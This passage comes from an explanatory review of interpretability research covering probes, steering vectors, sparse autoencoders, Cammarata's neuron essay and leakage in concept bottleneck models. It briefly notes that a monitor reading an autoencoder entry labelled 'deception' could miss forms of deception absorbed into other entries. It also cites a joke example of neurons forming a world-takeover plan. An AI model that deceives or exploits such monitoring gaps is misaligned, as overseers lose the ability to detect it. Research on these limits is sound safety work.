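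*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined whether the points between two days also lie on the ring. It used 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", which vary the balance between two days in five steps. It recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the final full stop and compared their angles with those of the two days. If the ring were a continuous scale, the activations should move along the arc from Monday towards Tuesday as the balance shifts. The title suggests spokes instead, presumably a separate direction for each day, in which case the circle would be only a pattern among seven points.

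Lee and colleagues list several more curved sets from recent work. Two papers from 2025 found spirals, one for numbers in two-digit addition and the other for the periodic table. An older type of network used concentric layers to store a word's position in a sequence. Researchers found a linear representation for the relation from a country to its capital, but none for some other relations, such as the one from a company to its chief executive. The difference depended on how often the two words in a relation occur together in text.

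### What a successful probe leaves open

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, also has the weekday circle, but it solves few of the weekday problems. Someone who looked only at its activations would find a good representation of the days and might expect GPT-2 to be able to count them. A probe shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use it.

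A probe may also track a correlate, as with fish and water. In an example from Park and colleagues, French texts are disproportionately about men, so a probe trained to recognise French may also use signs of male subjects, which would make it less reliable on French texts about women. Word pairs such as "king" and "roi" avoid this because they differ in language but not in gender. Classifying a few examples correctly also does little to determine a probe's direction. The direction ⅓ × (2, −1, 2) with a threshold of 2.5 and the direction (1, −2, 1) with a threshold of 0 classify all four animals alike. A new animal with the activation (5, 4, 2) scores 3.3 on the first and −1 on the second, so only the first classifies it as a fish.

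A failed probe is also inconclusive. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and used probes to test whether its activations contained the board position. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on both whose stone it is and which colour that player has. If +1 stands for a stone of mine and for my playing black, and −1 for the opposites, then the product is +1 for black stones and −1 for white ones. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot reproduce that product. A nonlinear probe could, but it would then be doing part of the computation that its user attributes to the network.

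In this case, the first human concept that people tried matched poorly, and a slightly different one matched almost perfectly, so the choice of concept can matter as much as the method. Even when a concept is stored as a direction, it may not be recoverable with a weighted sum of neuron activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) treats linear storage and linear recovery as separate assumptions, and finds a measurable gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover when many directions share few neurons.

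### Vectors for 512 concepts

Most studies of concept vectors cover a few dozen concepts at most. A study in *Science* in February 2026, led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, extracted vectors for 512. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the work, describe the method:

1. Collect prompts and label each one according to whether it contains the concept.
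2. At each layer, train a nonlinear predictor to recover the label from the activation at the end of the prompt.
3. Find the direction in which a small change to the activation alters the predictor's answer most, on average over the prompts. This is the concept vector for that layer.
4. To steer, add a multiple of each layer's vector to that layer's activations while the model writes. To detect the concept, combine the scores from all layers in a final predictor.

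The predictor can pick up patterns that a weighted sum would miss, but step 3 still produces a direction. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) includes this kind of predictor among five methods of finding a concept vector, along with linear regression, logistic regression and the difference between two averages. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the nonlinear predictor was only slightly better than linear methods at recognising made-up statements in Llama 3.1 8B, with 93.8% accuracy against 92.9% for linear regression. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, judged the text itself and was right in 65.2% of cases. On another set of such statements, the three scored 68.4%, 66.1% and 66.9% respectively. These differences are within the margin of error, so reading activations is not always better than asking a model.

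According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the 512 concepts fell into five classes and included fears, moods and locations. The researchers worked with large open models, including Llama and DeepSeek. Finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. Steering also worked in Chinese and Hindi, which is some evidence that the vectors are more than patterns of English words. It improved performance on practical tasks, such as translating programs from Python to C++. Newer and larger models were easier to steer.

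Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the models "have these concepts in them", even if not all of them are actively exposed. The experiments support the more limited claim that adding a vector can make a model produce text that people recognise as fearful or as being about a certain place. A model might respond to an added vector even if its activations never move in that direction on their own. The researchers also have to choose how much of the vector to add for each concept and each model, and they still want to adapt the method to particular inputs. They could not test closed commercial models such as Claude, because steering requires access to the activations.

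### Whether models group things as people do

In these experiments people chose the concepts and then looked for matching vectors. One can also group the model's vectors by an algorithm first and then compare the groups with human categories. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, did this with the classic data of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. They took the vectors for these items from more than 40 open models and used k-means to sort them into as many groups as people use. K-means is a standard algorithm that looks for groups in which each item is close to the group's average.

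They measured agreement with a score that is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The vectors that models assign to isolated words scored about 0.45 on average, and each model's best layer scored about 0.55. Model size made little difference. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger, and even word2vec came close to modern models. This fits Nava and Wyart's finding that simple counts of which words occur together contain much of the hierarchy of concepts.

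The models matched human judgments of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues ranked the items in each category by how close their vectors were to the category's vector, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared that order with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. BERT reached 0.38, and most models of the kind used in chatbots stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the vectors for isolated words. On these figures, the models roughly capture which things count as birds, but capture little of how typical each bird is.

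The paper explains the difference by compression. It rates a grouping C of items X by the sum

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from the group's average)

in which a lower total is better. The first term is the number of *bits*, or yes-or-no answers, that the group supplies about which item is meant. Dividing eight items into two groups of four supplies 1 bit, and dividing them into four pairs supplies 2. Smaller groups therefore cost more bits but have less spread. The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that are better suited to flexible reasoning.

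The compression result is weak evidence of a mismatch because k-means looks for groups that minimize the spread between model vectors, which is the same quantity the result measures. Human categories were not fitted to those vectors, so they would be expected to do worse even if people and models had very similar concepts. The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the angle between two word vectors in Euclidean geometry, and training does not determine which geometry is right. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the measurements rather than the models.

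## The units of a network's own vocabulary

Researchers can divide a network's activations into units and then ask what each unit stands for, instead of starting with a human concept and looking for it in the network. If each unit had one meaning, translation might be as simple as writing that meaning down. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many researchers gave up on them because a single neuron often seemed to have several unrelated meanings. They trained a second network to extract better units. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to make the case against neurons, argued that he had been wrong.

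### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to inputs that people see as unrelated. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* describes a neuron in it that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and reports the usual view at the time, that nobody could find a feature these things share. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats such neurons as widespread in language models too.

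The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons. Here is a way to fit three features into two neurons:

| The photograph shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 |
| A car | 0 | 1 |
| A piano | 1 | 1 |

Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 responds to cats and pianos and neuron 2 to cars and pianos. The next layer can still distinguish all three. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is positive only for the cat, neuron 2 minus neuron 1 only for the car, and the sum of the two minus 1 only for the piano. The arrangement fails for a photograph of a cat and a car together, because it gives (1, 1), the same as a piano. If that happens once in 10,000 photographs, the network gains an extra feature and makes few errors, which is why superposition should work best for features that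 rarely occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple".

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network with two neurons has only two features, and stores "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, although each feature could have had its own neuron. A neuron that seems polysemantic may also have a single meaning that the observer doesn't know. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical case of a direction that tracks entropy. The examples that activate it may look like a random assortment to a researcher who has hardly studied thermodynamics.

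### How a sparse autoencoder finds its entries

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction of length 1, and there are usually many more entries than neurons. Leaving out some constants, an activation x goes through these steps:

1. For each entry, an encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x and replaces a negative result with 0. This gives the entries' strengths, a₁ to aₘ.
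2. A decoder multiplies each direction d by its strength and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ.
3. The training program adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The coefficient λ sets the weight of this penalty.

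Training for reconstruction alone would not find the three features in the example, because a dictionary with only the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two neurons, already reconstructs every activation perfectly. To reproduce a piano, it needs both entries at strength 1, which gives a penalty of 2λ. A single entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the piano at strength 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. If the data contain enough pianos, training therefore favours a dictionary with a separate entry for them. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by using long directions with tiny strengths.

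A common variant, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the K strongest entries for each input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a small one-layer language model and extracted many features that people could interpret.

### Entries that split, vary and fall silent

A dictionary of this kind can fail as a translation even if it reconstructs activations well. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) examined 36 dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. They used the spelling of *tokens*, the words and word fragments the model reads, as the test case because everyone agrees which tokens begin with "s".

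One fault is *splitting*, in which an entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. This happens often. For a typical letter, the tokens covered by its entry in a dictionary of about 4,000 entries were spread over 579 entries in a dictionary of about 65,000, and those 579 entries together covered only three quarters of the tokens. Someone translating "begins with s" would find one entry for it in the small dictionary and hundreds of partial ones in the large dictionary. The training procedure doesn't determine which size is right. A larger dictionary can usually reconstruct activations better, so choosing by reconstruction would lead to ever larger ones.

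The result also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Zhang, Lin and Lee trained each type of dictionary ten times on synthetic data and found that the starting numbers could substantially change how well a single entry matched a concept, although the general trends stayed the same. Two teams studying the same network can therefore end up with different vocabularies.

Some information is also lost. The researchers measured matches with *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a test finds most of the right items and accepts few wrong ones. On photographs of ten kinds of object, a linear classifier applied to the original activations scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of dictionary entries reached 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with the penalty. The gap is large, although the comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on the same photographs' labels.

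Sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable entries even in language models whose weights are still random, possibly because random weights pass on structure already in the text. If so, an entry that responds neatly to the names of cities may reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the network has learned, and researchers need to compare a dictionary's average interpretability score with the score from a random network.

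*Absorption* follows directly from the penalty. Suppose that (1, 0) stands for "begins with s" and that (0, 1) stands for whatever is special about words in "st". The activation is then (1, 0) for "salt" and (1, 1) for "stasis". Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. One has the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (1, 0) and a combined entry (0.71, 0.71):

| Word | Penalty with separate entries | Penalty with a combined entry |
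|---|---|---|
| "salt" | λ | λ |
| "stasis" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The combined entry already includes the s, so "stasis" needs one active entry instead of two. But this leaves the entry for s inactive on "stasis", so that entry now means roughly "begins with s, unless it begins with st". In the piano example, the same reduction in active entries gave the right answer. Here it breaks the inference people make from "begins with st" to "begins with s", because the entry for st is active and the entry for s is not. A monitor that watches an entry labelled "deception" would have the same kind of gap if a particular form of deception had its own entry.

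In one of the 36 dictionaries, the entry for s was inactive on 682 test tokens that begin with s. One other entry accounted for 306 of these. It responds to "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens begin with s. The two entries therefore overlap, whereas the simple account suggests that the narrower one sits inside the broader one. None of the 7,067 entries that absorbed part of a letter lay inside the entry for that letter.

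Allowing more active entries reduces absorption but brings back polysemanticity. In the largest Top-K dictionaries, absorption affected 22–32% of a letter's tokens on average when K, the number of active entries, was 20 to 40, and at most 2.4% when K was 160 or more. At K = 640, however, the main entry for a letter was active on at least half the tokens of about nine letters.

### A round trip for 1,628 concepts

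Zhang, Lin and Lee also tested whether a human concept survives a round trip through a dictionary. They used formal concept analysis, which arranges concepts in a *lattice*, an order from general to specific. For each of 1,628 human concepts and each of the 36 dictionaries, the trip went as follows:

1. Find all the entries that are active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens, and take the one that is active on the fewest tokens overall.
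2. Find the smallest human concept that contains at least 70% of that entry's tokens.
3. Count the trip as a success if this is the original concept.

Only about 180 of the 58,608 trips (0.3%) succeeded. Another 37.5% ended at a broader concept, and none ended at a narrower one. In the rest, there was no suitable entry, no concept to return to, or only a concept that partly overlaps with the original. In one dictionary, for example, the best entry for tokens that begin with "wa" is the one for w. Only 52% of that entry's tokens begin with w, but 83% contain it, so "begins with wa" comes back as a broader concept, something like "contains w".

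The design explains part of this result. Both steps look for something that contains the previous item, so a concept can easily grow but can hardly shrink. The list of concepts is also unusual, since all but 47 concern spelling or form. Of these, 1,101 are three-letter beginnings such as "str", half of which have at most 76 tokens, and there is little reason to expect a dictionary to have an entry for each. The 26 single letters did better, with 6% returning overall and about half returning in the small Top-K dictionaries when K was 20 to 40.

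The researchers set the 70% threshold by hand and checked only some alternatives. In one check, they had a language model describe the entry for a letter, then looked for the entry that best fitted the description. This recovered the original entry in 26% of cases when they chose entries as in step 1, and in 66% when they chose the entry with the highest F1. The 0.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of human vocabulary survives translation in general.

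The finding that entries rarely match letters is more robust. Only 5% of the entries chosen for a letter matched it closely, and choosing by F1 gave the same 5%. The network does encode the first letter, since a linear probe on the original activations identified it with 95.8% accuracy. But the typical entry for a letter responds to nearly all the tokens that start with it, and to 2.7 times as many tokens in total. The entry for b also responds to "getBean" and "listBox", and the extra tokens tend to have the letter in second position. The dictionary seems to contain a similar concept, roughly "the letter near the start".

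This also disrupts the hierarchy of concepts. For people, "tw" belongs only under t. In a dictionary with entries for "t near the start" and "w near the start", it can belong under both, and in one dictionary it ended up under w. Weekdays have their own entries, but these are often outside the entry for time.

Starting from the dictionary gives more encouraging results. Entries for Reuters and CNN, for instance, both fall under one for news media. When the broader entry was itself fairly specific, 70% of such pairs made sense as a category and a broader category containing it. But most entries fall only under very broad ones, and 3% of those pairs made sense. So people can partly understand how a dictionary is organized, even though it doesn't contain their own way of organizing concepts.

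### How well a label fits

People who use these dictionaries seldom look at the entries directly. They read labels, which a language model usually writes after seeing examples that activate the entry. The website Neuronpedia shows two such labels for one entry from Gemma 2 27B. One is "recursive programming concepts", and the other describes the entry as detecting the string "recurs". Both labels fit "recursive function", so testing the entry on that phrase can't distinguish them. Better tests are "a function that calls itself", which fits only the first label, and "the infection recurs every spring", which fits only the second.

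Tests often use equal numbers of examples that do and don't activate the entry, which makes labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose an entry is active on 1,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, and its label fits all of these but also 2% of the others. In a sample with 1,000 tokens of each kind, the label wrongly covers only 20, and its F1 is 0.99. In the whole vocabulary, it wrongly covers 1,980, and its F1 is 0.50. Zhang, Lin and Lee found a similar gap for the letter b, where a label scored 0.93 on the test sample and 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

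A language model also wrote labels for a random sample of entries, and it could answer that there was no clear pattern. It labeled 79% of them, but only 26% of the sampled entries had a label that passed a test on new tokens, which required an accuracy of at least 75% averaged over active and inactive tokens. A convincing label is therefore much easier to get than a correct one, and the same is true for neurons.

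### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid several of these faults. Nobody has to choose how many there are, they don't change when someone trains a second dictionary, and they lose none of the information in their layer. The main argument for dictionaries was that an explanation in terms of neurons would need far too many of them. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, *circuits*, which are sets of units that together produce a certain behaviour, are as sparse when made of neurons as when made of dictionary entries. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. This makes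 neurons usable units, though 100 neurons can control a behaviour without each having one meaning.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata makes the stronger claim that most neurons do have one meaning, or a few related ones. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. He argues that the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was misread, because the network's design made its later layers overflow and weak tools made the result look worse. When he retrained the network with a modernized design, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions were coarser, with one neuron covering many kinds of car, for example, but they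 did not combine unrelated things.

The smaller versions are the most informative part of this evidence, because superposition should be strongest in a network that is short of neurons. Two older results are harder to reconcile with it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where neurons respond to curves at various angles. The dictionaries contained detectors for angles that no single neuron seemed to cover, and they divided some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. An overflow in the later layers can't explain that. The post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that a design change in language models raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%, but possibly by hiding other features where they are harder to find. Counting readable neurons would not reveal whether something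 similar happened here.

### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata's most striking example is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He looked again at the images that activate it for a common feature, and decided that it detects a V shape, found in a cat's face and the front of a car. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

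Cammarata chose the V shape after seeing the cats and cars, so they are weak evidence for it. The flames and pool tables are better evidence, because someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not have predicted them. The V-shape reading should also explain the cat legs in the older descriptions. If it holds up, the neuron was polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary of nouns. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes the same point with the English word "gate", which might seem to have two meanings to people whose language has separate words for pedestrian and vehicle gates.

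The things a neuron responds to don't always share a shape. Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts responding to new things during training, each an extension of something it already detected. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but the first and last have nothing obvious in common, as with Wittgenstein's games. Superposition would instead combine things in one neuron merely because they seldom interfere with each other.

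The difference matters for predicting what a neuron will do next. If a neuron gains meanings in small steps, its known meanings help predict the unknown ones, but under superposition they don't help at all. The difference matters less for reading a single activation, because in both cases one still has to find out whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself".

### What the 90% figure measures

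Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. A *pole* is apparently one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. If so, a neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one main function each, not as one neuron with two functions.

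In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, his project had found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The differences are considerable:

- GPT-2 XL is a much older and smaller model than Qwen3-32B.
- In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a neuron passed if the explanation captured more than half of the variation in its activation. The new audit asks whether a neuron has one main job.
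- The new figure depends on how much weak activations count. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Considering only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

A later check of GPT-2 XL removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, with a sampling error of about 4 percentage points either way. Since the network is the same as in 2023, the whole rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion. How much comes from each is unknown, which matters because a looser criterion, unlike better tools, may raise the figure without people understanding the network any better.

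Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the criterion. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata accepts that the number depends on what one counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. He replies that the exact score matters less than the reason things share a neuron. He also warns that apparent second meanings can come from poor tools. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool covered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Another neuron responded to "pr" and, for no visible reason, to encoded web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found words with "pr"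 in them.

These are good reasons to check carefully before calling a neuron polysemantic, but a label still has to predict activations on new text, a test that most labels failed in the study by Zhang, Lin and Lee. Such a test would also show how loose the criterion is, because a vague label would predict activations on too much text. The essay announces a companion paper on larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters, but IBTimes UK describes the paper as still to come.

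Nanda's other objection would remain even if every label were accurate. Hindustan Times reports his worry that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron may play a different part in combination with others. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. And in a network with a million poles, the 2–4% that nobody understands would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles, enough to hold many circuits of the size that Arora and colleagues found.

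Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a crossword, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. Explaining the whole network might therefore be easier than finding one fuzzy concept, such as deception, in it. He calls the most optimistic version of this argument highly speculative. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. That estimate and the 90% figure can both be right, because labelling each neuron falls far short of explaining what the neurons compute together.

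OpenAI employees gave the essay some of its warmest praise, and one thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing partnering with Goodfire or acquiring it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

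## Networks made to reason through human concepts

Engineers can build a network that has to use human concepts, rather than search for those concepts inside a trained network. In a concept bottleneck model, the first stage turns an input, such as an x-ray, into scores for a fixed list of human concepts, and the second stage derives the answer from those scores alone.

### Correcting a concept by hand

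Researchers had built such models for particular tasks before Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave them their name and compared ways of training them. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. There were three ways of training the stages:

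- *Independent.* The second stage learns from the true concept labels and receives the first stage's scores only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential.* The first stage learns the concepts, and then the second stage learns from its scores.
- *Joint.* Both stages learn together, and training reduces the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the concept labels if that improves the answer.

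| Model | Typical x-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using human concepts lowered accuracy on the birds but not on the x-rays. This is probably because radiologists use the x-ray concepts to grade arthritis, whereas the 112 bird attributes may leave out something that distinguishes two species.

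Bottlenecks are attractive mainly because a user can correct them. If the model gives "bone spur" a high score and a radiologist sees that it is a flaw in the image, she can lower the score, and the second stage recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the true values. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the x-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, independent training did best, because its second stage was trained on true values. But in a jointly trained model with a small λ, the true values made the grades slightly worse, because the second stage had learned to rely on scores that no longer matched their names.

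### A second message in the same number

A bottleneck's scores can leak extra information, as the score for "round" did when it carried information about a tile's colour, and the second stage can use it. Suppose a model has only the concept "bone spur", and a score above 0.5 means yes. Among knees with a spur, the score is 0.91 if the joint space is normal and 0.97 if it is narrow, and only the narrow ones are severe cases. A second stage with the rule "severe if the score is above 0.94" grades all of these knees correctly. But "severe because of a bone spur" is a false explanation, since the mild knees have spurs too. Correcting the scores by hand also fails. If a doctor confirms the spur in a mild knee and sets the score to 1, the grade changes to severe, although she has only agreed with the model.

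*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage by how much the exact scores ĉ reduce the uncertainty about the answer y for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is uncertainty in bits. If half the knees with spurs are severe, knowing that a knee has a spur leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage among these knees is 1 bit.

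Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. They trained a first stage to score the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the right answer was always no. A second network then had to tell from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although the true concept labels would have allowed only guessing, at 50%. Their explanation is that a concept's score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so the score preserves some of the differences between images.

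A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent concepts applied, but the model had slots for only two of them. The true values of those two determine the answer only when they agree. Performance was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen yes case ranks above a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting half. The two values disagree in half of the yes cases and half of the no cases, so a quarter of the pairs tie, and the best possible result from those two values alone is 1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875. A network given the true values reached this limit, but the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the slot did not reliably represent that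 concept.

A representation aligned with a person's concepts, as Marconato and colleagues define alignment, could not leak in this way. These experiments show that training on correct concept labels is not enough to produce such a representation.

### What yes-or-no values cost

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the extra information in the bone spur example, since 0.91 and 0.97 both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer, so accuracy should have been about 0.5. Accuracy was high with the exact scores and fell to about 0.5 with the rounded ones.

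On real tasks too, some of the accuracy lost to rounding is accuracy the model should not have had, because its vocabulary was incomplete. But rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty. If a blurred photograph gives "red wing" a score of 0.51, rounding turns this into the same yes as 0.99, so the second stage can no longer rely more on the attributes that are clearly visible. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) adds that when the second stage learns from true concept labels, the stages cannot adapt to each other during training. Independent training, which works this way, misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training. These two figures do not show how much of the difference comes from useful adaptation and how much from leakage.

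Rounding does not fully solve the problem either, because many yes-or-no values together can carry a lot of information that none of their names describes. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than expected. Another option is a *side channel*, a separate path for information outside the vocabulary. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that side channels improve accuracy but make the model harder to interpret and correct. For example, if a doctor deletes a bone spur from the list of concepts, the side channel may still pass information about it to the second stage.

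### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

Labelling every training image with every concept is expensive. A *post-hoc* bottleneck avoids this by taking its concept labels from a different set of images or from another AI model. It leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a *concept projection*, which turns activations into concept scores, and a classifier that uses those scores.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept projection faithful if it has the lowest possible average error against the true concepts on the inputs of the actual task. With the usual error measures, each score is then the expected value of the concept given the input:

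π(f(x)) = E[c | x]

Here f(x) is the activation for input x, π is the projection, and c is 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't. If seven in ten images that look like x show something striped, the score s for "striped" should be 0.7, which minimizes the average squared error, 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s². The equation assumes that the projection is flexible enough to produce such values, but even the best weighted sum may be far from them.

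A score can be faithful and still leak information. If spurs are harder to see in knees with a normal joint space, 0.91 and 0.97 may both be correct probabilities of a spur, and the second stage can still use the difference between them. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore treat unfaithfulness and leakage as separate faults.

They also argue that accuracy on the task doesn't show that a projection is faithful, because a classifier can recover the original activations from meaningless scores. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b, and the original network answers yes if a + b is above 4. Someone labels two arbitrary sums with the names of concepts:

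"striped" = 2a + b
"red" = a − b

Twice the first score minus the second is 3a + 3b, so a classifier with the rule "yes if 2 × striped − red is above 12" always gives the same answer as the original network, even though neither score has anything to do with stripes or redness. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that bottlenecks with real concepts were about as accurate as ones with the same number of random projections.

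For a direct test they used synthetic images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They compared the learned classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right:

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Accuracy, learned classifier | Accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
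| True labels, images of a very different kind | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, which matches images with text | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, which detects named objects | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal the faults. The share of correct concept scores can also mislead, because most concepts are absent from most of these images. A projection that marks nearly every concept as absent is usually right but can hardly identify an object. The low figure for Grounding DINO may not apply to photographs, because that model was trained on natural images and these images show geometric shapes on a white background.

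Random labelling errors did little damage. Flipping a random quarter of the labels lowers the average label from 1 to 0.75 where the concept is present and raises it from 0 to 0.25 where it is absent, so a threshold of 0.5 still works. Systematic errors don't average out, so if a labelling model marks a boat wherever there is water, the projection learns to do the same.

### When the vocabulary lacks a concept

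Even if the score for every named concept is faithful, a missing concept can make those scores change in unexpected ways. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances to the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. If she dives into the ocean, both shrink, and she cannot explain this without a concept of depth.

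Parisini and colleagues look for such cases in a network by comparing the directions of two known concepts, q₁ and q₂, with an unlabelled direction d from a sparse autoencoder. Writing s(u, v) for the similarity of two directions, from −1 to 1, they call the three frustrated if

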